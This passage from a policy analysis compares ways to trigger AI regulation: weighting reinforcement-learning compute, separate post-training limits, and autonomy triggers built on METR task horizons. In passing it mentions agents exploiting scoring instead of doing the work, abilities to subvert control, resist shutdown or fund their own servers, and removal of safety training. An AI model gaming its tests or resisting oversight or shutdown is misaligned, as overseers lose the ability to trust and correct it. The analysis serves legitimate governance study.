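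The gain also includes the effect of longer thinking when the model answers. The Epoch AI researchers estimate from Anthropic's Claude models, which can run with or without extended thinking, that training and longer thinking contribute about equally. If that holds for o1, its gain of 9 is a threefold gain from training multiplied by a threefold gain from thinking time. Counting only the training gain would cut the weight fourfold, from 40 to 10. Ord attributes most of the gain to thinking time. Regulators still have some reason to attribute the whole gain to reinforcement learning, because that training lets a model make good use of the extra time.

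The choice of benchmark can change the weight even more. Davidson and colleagues reviewed InstructGPT, OpenAI's early method for getting a model to follow instructions, which combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. It took about 0.31% of the original training compute. The gain was more than 3,900 at following instructions and more than 130 on some other language tests, but there was no gain on many tests. The corresponding weights for the same training are over 1.2 million, over 40,000 and zero. Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results and don't place high confidence in any single estimate, but no plausible error would account for the differences between these weights.

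Reasoning models vary less than that, but still by a lot. One version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks the Epoch AI researchers compared showed essentially no improvement. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can easily check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and less well for creative writing.

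A developer that trains on mathematics and one that trains on operating a computer would therefore need different weights. The second weight may be impossible to measure. Calculating compute-equivalent gain requires a curve showing how performance rises with pre-training alone. If models without reinforcement learning fail nearly every long computer task whatever their size, that curve is flat and no amount of pre-training matches the trained agent. The Epoch AI researchers also mention that a very large gain can imply a pre-training run that would need more text than exists. The method is thus weakest for the ability regulators most want to weight, which is working alone on long tasks.

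### Base models and kinds of operation

The same reinforcement learning also has different effects on different base models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning to teach them to solve chess puzzles. Models trained on more games improved faster per unit of reinforcement learning, and a one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. A weight that was right for a weak base model would tend to be too low for a strong one.

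The results also depended on the scoring method. Reinforcement learning steadily raised the share of puzzles that models solved on a single attempt. But when any success in sixteen attempts counted, the larger models barely improved and sometimes got slightly worse, which implies a weight of zero or below for reinforcement-learning compute. Either measure could suit a regulator, because an agent working unsupervised usually has to get each step right the first time, while a criminal looking for one working exploit can make many attempts.

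Shen and colleagues also estimate that the best share of a fixed budget to give to reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. A developer that divides its budget well keeps adding reinforcement learning until one more operation there helps as much as one more operation of pre-training. At that point, the plain total is right to count the next operation of either kind equally, even though reinforcement learning's average weight over the whole run is higher. If the law counted the next reinforcement-learning operation nine times, a developer close to the limit would have a reason to move compute back into pre-training and end up with a slightly worse model for the same money.

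Regulators could try to measure weights cheaply on small models, but some results would not carry over to larger ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* separates improvements whose benefit depends on the amount of compute from those that help about equally at any scale. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, helps about equally at any scale. Ord's estimate suggests that the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on the amount of compute.

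Reinforcement-learning operations also differ from one another. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides them into generating rollouts, updating the model and scoring the attempts. Scoring takes almost no compute if a simple rule can check the answer, but a lot if another language model has to read it. The 32 chips that scored answers for the Thomson 1 models could perform up to 6.2 × 10^21 operations a day at the peak speed given in *Thomson*. A weight of 10 would count that as 6.2 × 10^22, although a developer using automatic tests might get equally good scores with almost no compute.

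Developers also use reinforcement learning to make models refuse dangerous requests and behave as people want. Pistillo and Villalobos consider it undesirable to count this training even at the ordinary rate. A weight of 10 would give a developer just under the limit a reason to do less of it. Exempting safety training would remove that incentive, but it could tempt developers to relabel other training as safety work.

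### The precedent of number formats

The idea of weighting operations differently predates the argument about reinforcement learning. An informal proposal for international oversight of large training runs would have counted compute in "standard FLOPs", with a coefficient for each number format. An operation on 8-bit numbers would count as 1, one on a common 4-bit format as 0.7, one on 16-bit numbers as 1.2 and one on 64-bit numbers as 1.33. The coefficients were negotiable, but ideally they would be based on how well models predicted text after training runs that differed only in number format. The European Commission, by contrast, counts operations in all formats equally.

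Such coefficients show that a weighted count is arithmetically workable, but they are much easier to set than an RL weight. The highest is less than twice the lowest, so a mistake does little harm, and researchers can change the format while keeping the rest of the training run the same. Reinforcement learning changes the data, the objective and what the model can do, and the estimates for o1 alone range from 10 to 800.

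Heim and Koessler suggest that effective compute might become a kind of "GDP per capita" for AI performance if researchers could agree on a standard basket of benchmarks. A regulator could use such a basket to calculate an average weight, which might narrow the range. The result would still depend on how many of the tests involved mathematics and how many involved working alone on a computer. Heim and Koessler think that effective compute currently suits companies' internal use, such as deciding when to test a model during training.

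### A rough weight or a weight of 1

Supporters of weighting could accept all these objections and reply that an unweighted total is also a guess, because setting w at 1 assumes that reinforcement learning adds no more ability per operation than pre-training. For reasoning models, that assumption appears to be wrong by at least a factor of ten on some important tests. A weight of 20 might also be wrong, but the error would be smaller.

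The worked example can be used to test this reply. In the table below, model A has the smaller amount of reinforcement learning and model B has the larger. Model C has had as much training as B, but on tasks that did not improve the ability the regulator cares about.

| Model | Equivalent pre-training (FLOP) | Count with w = 1 | Count with w = 9 | Count with w = 20 | Count with w = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
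| A | 1.5 × 10^26 | 4.5 times too low | 2.6 times too low | 1.7 times too low | correct |
| B | 3 × 10^26 | 5 times too low | correct | 2.1 times too high | 4.1 times too high |
| C | 3 × 10^25 | 2 times too high | 10 times too high | 21 times too high | 41 times too high |

The reply holds for models A and B, where any of the three higher weights gives a smaller error than a weight of 1, and a weight of 20 is never off by much more than a factor of two. For model C, a weight of 1 is the best of the four and 20 is far too high. So whether a rough weight improves the count depends on how much of the industry's reinforcement learning goes into abilities that could do serious harm. Much of it goes into programming, which is close to hacking, and this favours a higher weight, at least for cyber risk. The case is weaker for biological risk, because a computer can't easily check the result of a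 laboratory procedure.

A more accurate total doesn't always change the legal result, either. All three models are over the EU's limit at any weight. Under California's limit of 10^26, the plain total misses both A and B, weights of 9 and 20 catch B but not A, and a weight of 40 catches both. Every weight greater than 1 in the table also puts C over California's limit.

Including C would matter little if the law worked only as the first filter that Heim and Koessler describe. Legislators who accept such false alarms could instead lower the limit without weighting reinforcement learning, but that would cover the wrong models. With a weight of 10, a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 10^24 of reinforcement learning counts as 1.4 × 10^25 and is over the EU's limit. Without the weight, the EU would have to lower its limit below 5 × 10^24 to cover this model. That would also cover every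 model pre-trained with more than that, including simple chatbots with hardly any reinforcement learning.

Erben, Negele and colleagues think that compute thresholds work best for identifying the ten to twenty most advanced models, not for tracking a fixed level of capability, so a weight only needs to put models in roughly the right order. Legislators could test several values on known models and choose one that covers the agents they are worried about without adding too many others. Setting w would then be a policy choice, much like setting the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26, and legislators wouldn't need to claim that one operation of reinforcement learning equals an exact number of pre-training operations. They would need developers to report reinforcement-learning compute separately to run this test, and a law that requires only a total doesn't make developers do so.

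## The case for a separate post-training threshold

Once developers report post-training compute separately, a legislature could give that figure its own limit instead of multiplying it by a weight. The law would cover a model when

C(all training) > L or C(post-training) > L(post)

where L is the existing limit and L(post) is the new one. Nobody then has to decide how many pre-training operations one reinforcement-learning operation is worth, because the rule never converts one into the other.

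The new limit can be absolute, meaning a fixed number of operations such as 10^24 FLOP, or relative, meaning a share of the compute used to train the original model, such as one third. A one-third limit is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP, about three times the absolute limit, and 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP for a model pre-trained with 10^27 FLOP, about 330 times the absolute limit.

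A draft treaty, a vetoed California bill and the European Commission's guidelines each contain a worked-out threshold for post-training. Their drafters were mostly thinking about people who train an existing model further, not about large companies using reinforcement learning on their own new models.

### A treaty limit for old models

The strictest version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Its example treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps all three figures.

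The treaty sets the lower limit because of models that already exist. According to the treaty's notes, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many of these models, and no treaty can stop people from running their copies. The treaty would therefore let people keep using existing models but try to limit any further training to 10^23 FLOP.

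The treaty counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, whatever the method. Otherwise, someone could train an old model on another 9 × 10^23 FLOP of web text and call that a pre-training run within the general limit.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run would cost around a million dollars, so a run at the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would cost roughly $100,000. It also calculates that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored, would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The same chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so the post-training limit would be much easier to break in secret.

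MIRI did not base 10^23 on measurements of what that much post-training can do. It says the effect of post-training compute on performance is poorly understood, and it describes the general limit as a gamble. It would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. The treaty therefore also allows only approved techniques in runs above 10^22 and restricts research into much more efficient training. Even so, the conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) concedes that new development methods could make the agreement less effective. A national law that borrowed the 10^23 threshold without the other protections would probably go out of date faster.

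### SB 1047 and fine-tuners

California's SB 1047 had a much higher limit. Its final text, quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning one of those models, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation counts, but not the dollar figures.

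SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold was meant to protect people who build on open models. Calvin, writing for an advocacy group that backed the bill, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would not have counted as a developer and would have had no duties. The threshold also divided responsibility. According to the law firm Foley (2024), a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP counted as a derivative of the original model, so the original developer kept some responsibility for it. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz strongly disagreed that any fine-tuning by others, however slight, should end a developer's responsibility for its model.

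At Heim and Koessler's 2024 chip costs, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, the same run would cost about $10 million by 2026. After that, the dollar threshold would determine which fine-tuners the law covered, and the amount of computing exempt from it would double every two years.

The wording might not have suited reinforcement learning either. In the analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, fine-tuning means adjusting a trained model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". Rollouts, the attempts a model generates during training, probably count as additional data, but a company could argue that they don't because the model produces them itself. Foley's list of derivatives also includes copies with modified post-training "other than fine-tuning", and gives no compute limit for them. A company that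 won the argument might have been able to do a great deal of reinforcement learning on a covered model without becoming the developer of a new one.

### The EU's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified version counts as one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks itself. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect those risks.

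If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't.

The consultation draft set an absolute limit of roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*. Another law firm, Mason Hayes & Curran, reports that the draft also applied this limit to an organisation modifying its own model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the final version applies only to downstream companies. For a company modifying a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the limit rose about a thousandfold between the two versions.

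The Commission chose a relative limit because training on a fixed amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed limit would therefore treat people who modify large models more harshly. That is a good reason to adjust for the number of parameters, but the original model's compute also depends on how much data its developer used. With the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × P × D, a third of the original compute is

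(1/3) × 6 × P × D = 6 × P × (D/3)

which is enough to train the same model on a third as many tokens again. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, a modifier can train on up to 5 trillion. If the original was the same size but its developer used 1.5 trillion tokens, the modifier can use only half a trillion, although each token costs the same to train on in both cases. A limit proportional to the number of parameters alone would fit the Commission's argument better.

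One third is also a high threshold. The Commission expected few modifications to reach it in 2025 and adopted the rule mainly for the future. OpenAI probably turned GPT-4o into o1 with less than 10% extra compute. An outside company that did the same to someone else's model would not become a provider under this test. To cover that company, the threshold would have to be below 10%, or below 1% if Ord's estimate of about 1% is right.

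This is the only one of the three limits in use. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers, including fines, since 2 August 2026.

### The precedent for biological models

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, treated one kind of training more strictly than the rest. It set the reporting limit at 10^26 operations for most models but at 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences. The order gave biological models their own limit instead of converting operations on biological data into operations on text. Both limits were placeholders until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions.

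A post-training threshold would copy that approach but would be harder to apply. The order classified whole models by their main training data, so a general model trained partly on genomes was still subject to the higher limit. A post-training threshold has to divide a single model's training into two parts. It must also work when post-training is the smaller part, whereas the word "primarily" meant that minor parts of the training data didn't affect how the order classified a model.

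### What an absolute limit would catch

The forty-person company with the hacking tool is the strongest example in favor of a separate threshold. Its $3 million of reinforcement learning, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would have to be multiplied by a weight of about 25 to reach California's limit. An absolute post-training limit of 10^24 FLOP would cover the company regardless of how much compute the original developer used.

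Two of the other designs do worse here. The EU's one-third rule would cover the company only if the original model took less than about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which excludes work on one of the largest open models. SB 1047 would not have covered the company because it used too few operations and spent too little. The treaty would cover it, since the company would be at forty times the limit.

Regulators also need to know less to set this threshold than to set the weight w. The right value of w changes with the amount of reinforcement learning, but regulators can set a threshold by deciding only how much post-training should prompt them to look at a model. They could start from agents that already worry them and set the threshold just below the amounts of post-training those agents received.

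In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) considered using compute to estimate how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. They concluded that researchers must first establish the relationship by experiment. Training methods differ in efficiency. Low-rank adaptation, for example, trains a small set of added parameters and takes less compute than updating the whole network. Removing skills from a model is also much easier than adding them, so someone stripping out a model's safety training may need far less compute than any plausible threshold.

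Pacchiardi and colleagues propose applying one common method at a time, in different amounts, to several models and comparing each model's abilities before and after. If compute predicts the change well enough, regulators can set a compute limit that corresponds to an acceptable change. This is similar to estimating a weight, but a regulator could concentrate on amounts of compute near the proposed limit.

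An absolute limit also doesn't account for how good the original model was. Suppose the EU kept its threshold of 10^25 FLOP and added a post-training limit of 5 × 10^23. One developer uses 6 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning on a model pre-trained with 8 × 10^24, and another uses the same amount on a model pre-trained with 10^23. The post-training limit would cover both models. Multiplying reinforcement-learning compute by 10 and keeping only the 10^25 threshold would cover just the first, since the weighted totals are 1.4 × 10^25 and 6.1 × 10^24. That is probably the better result, because Shen and colleagues found that stronger base models improve faster with reinforcement learning.

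Legislators could fix this by applying the post-training limit only to base models above a certain size, as SB 1047 did. A relative limit has the opposite problem. It allows the most post-training on the models that took the most compute to train, and those models often benefit most from it.

### Where post-training begins

A separate post-training limit gives developers a reason to move reinforcement learning earlier. The treaty's definition of pre-training includes reinforcement learning done before the developer adapts the model to particular tasks or domains. A developer training a new model could therefore do reinforcement learning during pre-training and face the limit of 10^24 instead of 10^23. Developers might also mix the stages for ordinary technical reasons, for example by alternating between web text and practice tasks.

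A law could define the category by method and count all the compute a developer uses to generate attempts, score them and train on the results, at any stage. But a developer could have a model attempt many tasks, keep the best attempts and add them to the pre-training text as synthetic data. The Commission's example of generating 100 samples and training on the best 10 has the same structure. If the legal definition includes this practice, it starts to cover ordinary data preparation, but leaving it out gives developers an easy way around the limit.

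One reply is that relabelling compute doesn't reduce the total, so a developer already over the main limit gains nothing by it. The treaty's inspectors would also see the training code and data before approving a run. This reply is weaker under a national law without inspectors, where the models that matter are those below the main limit.

A better reply is to choose a boundary that doesn't depend on the type of training. For old models, the treaty uses a date: anything done to a model that existed before the agreement is post-training. The EU uses a change of hands: the one-third rule applies when a different company trains the model further. Both are easier to establish than whether a given week of training was late pre-training or early post-training. (A change of hands can be unclear when a company fine-tunes a model through the provider's own service. The Commission suggests looking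 at who controls the weights.)

A separate threshold works best for models that have already been released, and less well when one company trains its own model from start to finish, as OpenAI did with o1 and GPT-5. The law would then have to rely on how the company itself divides its compute into stages, which an outsider may struggle to check. The Commission avoided this problem by keeping one total for everything a provider does to its own model, because techniques such as distillation and merging weights make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

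### Many small modifications

The treaty's limits apply to each training run, but its definition of a run leaves open whether successive runs on the same model count together. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would total nine times the post-training limit. Inspectors would probably notice, because they have to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP. A hundred runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP would reach the same total without needing approval, but they would take the largest unmonitored cluster almost two years.

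The EU rule has a similar gap. Suppose three companies in turn modify a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, and each adds 2 × 10^24. Together they add almost twice the one-third limit, but none of them crosses it alone. If each company may measure its third against the compute used to train the model it received, the allowance grows with each modification. Four modifications of just under a third each would bring the total to about three times the original compute, since (4/3)^4 is about 3.2.

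SB 1047's supporters deliberately accepted some of this. Calvin explains that only a person's own fine-tuning would have counted, because an open model may have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release. He expected common-law standards to stop people from coordinating their runs to evade the rule, but those standards don't address people who each improve on the previous person's release without coordinating.

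A running total attached to the model would close the gap. Each company that released a modified model would publish the post-training compute so far, and the next company would add its own. The last company might then take on duties largely because of earlier companies' work. That seems acceptable if the duty is to test the model, since the last company is releasing the newest version. Where earlier figures are missing, regulators could supply default values, as the Commission does when the original compute is unknown. But a small developer could no longer tell from its own budget whether the law applied, and the amendments Calvin describes were meant to give it that assurance.

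### Harmless post-training

Counting operations doesn't distinguish teaching a model Welsh from teaching it to break into networks. How much that matters depends on how the rules treat training above the limit. The treaty bans such training outright, so it needs exceptions. Its technical body may authorise safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe, including some runs above 10^24 FLOP. Each exception takes the developer time and requires officials to make a judgement.

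The EU needs fewer exceptions because it requires less. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning creates no provider duties, and a company that crosses the one-third line need only document its own changes and new training data. This burden is light for the Welsh model, unless the original model had systemic risk, in which case the heavier duties also apply. A legislature could limit the burden in that case too by requiring only a notification and a set of tests at first, as Heim and Koessler propose for compute thresholds in general.

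The number of harmless models above the limit could still be large. If post-training makes up 10% of a typical model's compute, every typical model with a total above 10^24 FLOP will exceed the treaty's post-training limit of 10^23. Copying that limit into EU law would in effect lower the main threshold of 10^25 tenfold. A post-training limit of 10^24 would avoid this, because a typical model would reach it only when its total reached 10^25 and the law already applied. The new limit would add only models with an unusually large share of post-training, and companies doing heavy training on other people's models. But it would have to rise if the typical share of post-training rose. At a share of 20%, a limit of 10^24 would cover ordinary models with totals of only 5 × 10^24.

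## The case for triggers on measured autonomy

An RL weight and a post-training limit both regulate what a developer puts into a model. An autonomy trigger starts from the finished model instead. The law would apply when

h > H

where h is the model's task horizon, meaning the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, and H is the length the legislature has chosen. A law could use this condition alone or next to a compute threshold, so that crossing either one would be enough.

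### How METR computes a task horizon

The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result.

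METR then timed professionals on the tasks, recording more than 800 attempts that totalled 2,529 hours. The professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so if one person took two hours and another took eight, the task counts as four hours long. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no measured time.

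Next, an AI agent tries the same tasks. The agent is a model plus a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff adjust the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, then run the agent six independent times on each task in the main set, with limits on time and tokens. They check for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. They count each run as a success or a failure, using human performance to set the pass mark for tasks with a continuous score.

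The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length in human time, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the agent's results. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

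The logarithms mean that lengthening a task from one hour to two reduces the odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from eight hours to sixteen. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's larger current set of 228 tasks. It holds fairly well except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI.

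Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.6, using logarithms to base 2:

p = σ(0.6 × (log2 16 − log2 t))

On an 8-hour task the bracket is 1, and the agent succeeds with probability σ(0.6), or 65%. On a 32-hour task it succeeds 35% of the time. To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8. σ(x) is 0.8 when x is about 1.39, so the bracket must be 1.39 / 0.6, or about 2.31. The 80% horizon is therefore 2.31 halvings below 16 hours:

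16 / 2^2.31 ≈ 3.2 hours

Kwa and colleagues found a gap of about this size in practice. The models they tested had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

A 16-hour horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can manage, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do, so a law that defined autonomy by running time would miss an agent that did a week's work in an afternoon. It would also cover an agent that was stuck in a loop for a week. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a 1,000-hour task, because many people could divide the problems among themselves.

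### Testing the model instead of counting its training

METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a comment on the US government's planned AI Action Plan, gives three reasons why autonomy matters. Systems that pursue bad goals over long periods could do harm much faster than was previously possible. Once systems can finish work without people, organisations will have strong incentives to remove people from the process to save money and time. And someone who stole a system that can do AI research could use it to build others designed for harm.

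All of these dangers depend on an agent completing many steps in a row and recovering when one goes wrong. A horizon test measures this ability by having the model attempt tasks, whereas a compute count is only indirect evidence of it. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and to improvements in adapting to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use, which are the abilities a regulator worried about agents would want to measure.

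The test also works whatever mix of methods produced the ability. For the forty-person company with the hacking tool, the horizon would reflect the original developer's pre-training, the company's own $3 million of reinforcement learning and the software around the model. Regulators would not need to choose a weight, decide where post-training begins or find out how much compute earlier companies had used. Leaving out the parent model's compute would not help a distilled model avoid the trigger. The result would also reflect any gains from longer thinking, because the agent can use it during the test. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* makes a similar argument for capability-based definitions in general.

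An autonomy trigger would also exempt some models. If the regulator were concerned with a model's ability to work alone on long tasks, a horizon test would exclude model C in the earlier table, which the higher weights wrongly brought under California's law.

But autonomy is neither necessary nor sufficient for serious harm. METR's comment lists cyber-offense and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons among the capabilities that directly threaten public safety. It lists long-horizon autonomy, automated AI research and the ability to subvert control as capabilities that amplify risk. A chatbot that coaches a novice through making a pathogen could be dangerous with hardly any autonomy, while an agent that can do a month of bookkeeping may be harmless. So the case for an autonomy trigger is strong for loss of control, automated research and cyberattacks that an agent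 carries out itself. It is weak for biological advice, which would still need a separate test.

A single number may also be a poor measure of so many abilities. In Kwa and colleagues' data, different models tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73, which supports placing the models on a single scale. But those tasks are mostly tidy software problems. An agent would need other skills to resist being shut down or to earn money to pay for its own servers, and a long time horizon on software tasks is only indirect evidence of those skills.

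### A halt at two months

The most specific proposal is in *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. It proposes halting development when METR's 50% horizon crosses two months, and an independent body would decide when that happens. The post's reasoning is that a good human researcher needs about two months, without AI, to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would accept. It concedes that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary and may be too permissive, but defends making a concrete commitment in advance.

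The post doesn't specify whether its two months are measured in working hours or calendar hours. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, so two months would be 334 hours, whereas two calendar months contain about 1,460. If horizons double every 3.5 months, as the post assumes, a model starting from 16 hours would reach 334 hours in about 15 months and 1,460 hours in about 23. The post expects "roughly, hopefully, two years to prepare". A statute with the same ambiguity would leave the date of a halt uncertain by about eight months.

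A larger difficulty is that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and even the lower reading of two months is about 20 times that. Longer tasks would not entirely solve this, because people working on a project for months usually consult colleagues and get feedback from a manager, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained. METR (2026), a note by one of the method's main authors, gives the example of a three-year horizon, which could mean either that an AI can replace a person who has a manager's normal feedback or that it can do the whole job alone. The note concludes that "there is no right answer" without tasks that involve repeated contact with a human. A legislature would have to choose one of these meanings before it could use the number.

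METR's request to the government was more modest. It recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, lead the writing of "narrowly-tailored formal standards for how and when AI developers should measure" critical capabilities, including long-horizon autonomy. It also suggested preparing three kinds of intervention in case they became warranted: reporting of training runs and outside oversight of safety plans, both above some threshold of scale, and tighter security and internal controls above some threshold of capability. Regulators could then still use compute or a similar measure to determine who has to report, and use autonomy to determine who has to take expensive precautions.

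### Autonomy levels in company frameworks

Some AI companies already attach duties to autonomy in their own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon) listed automated AI research or advanced autonomy among the dangers. Naver and xAI listed loss of control. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy used in that comparison.

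OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines these levels in terms that are far from a measured horizon. A model reaches the High level for self-improvement when its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI must then meet a stricter security standard. A model reaches the Critical level if it either is "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or produces a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and sustains this for several months. At that level OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

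The LessWrong post argues that neither Critical test can be measured, because the framework doesn't define a "generation" or say how many months count as "several". It also argues that the speed test would come too late, because six months at five times the 2024 pace is 30 months of progress, which the post rounds up to three years. According to the post, Anthropic used a twofold speed-up for its comparable threshold.

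OpenAI gives general autonomy a smaller role than self-improvement. In 2025 it split up its Model Autonomy category, kept self-improvement as a tracked category, and moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to a list of research categories without High or Critical levels. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long enough sequence of actions to cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". OpenAI said its threat models for these two abilities were not yet mature enough. This counts against a general autonomy trigger, because a company with full access to its own models did not think it could set levels for general autonomy yet.

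OpenAI does use autonomy in its other levels. A model can reach Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention". In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold and would need stronger safeguards. A trigger that combines autonomy with a particular danger has therefore already worked in practice. Such a trigger is narrower than a general horizon, so it would leave out the bookkeeping agent, but a regulator would need a separate test for each danger.

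Voluntary levels are also easy for a company to change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework as Astra approached the Critical level. The 2025 version already lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards, subject to some conditions, if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. METR's comment quotes a similar reservation in a Google DeepMind policy, which says that the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. A legal trigger would remove much of this problem by applying the same level to every company the law covers.

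Existing law already makes some use of capability thresholds. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Under both, developers choose the levels themselves, and only developers the law already covers have to choose any.

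OpenAI now supports shared capability thresholds too. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond "successive capability thresholds" (quoted in Downes, 2026). Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, considers the proposal a fancy way of having no limits. The proposal refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a standard for tracking progress. Developers lower perplexity mainly through pre-training. Reinforcement learning can make a model a much better agent without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a threshold on perplexity alone could miss the same models that a plain compute count misses.

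### SB 1047's equivalence clause

California came close to putting a capability test into law. The version of SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to a model trained with that much in 2024. Developers were to judge expected performance by the benchmarks commonly used to measure the general performance of leading models.

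The clause accounted for improving algorithms, so the law would still apply if a later developer matched a 10^26-operation model with a tenth of the compute. Legislators removed the clause in the Assembly, where they amended the bill repeatedly after critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation. The final bill instead had a $100 million training-cost requirement, which excluded the capable but cheaply trained models that the clause would have covered.

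The clause has several weaknesses as a template for an autonomy trigger. It referred to general performance, so a model with excellent exam scores but little ability to act alone could have met it. Its standard of comparison was also hypothetical, because the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, according to *Legal Considerations*. The wording also tied expected performance to the quantity of compute, so a company that had built a strong agent by distillation could have argued that nobody would expect such performance from so little compute. A trigger based on a measured horizon avoids that argument, but it can't apply until the model has been tested, whereas the Senate's clause allowed a forecast.

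### What a statute would have to fix

A legislature could leave much of the detail to NIST or another standards body, as METR suggested. Someone would still have to settle the following points before a law's coverage could depend on a horizon.

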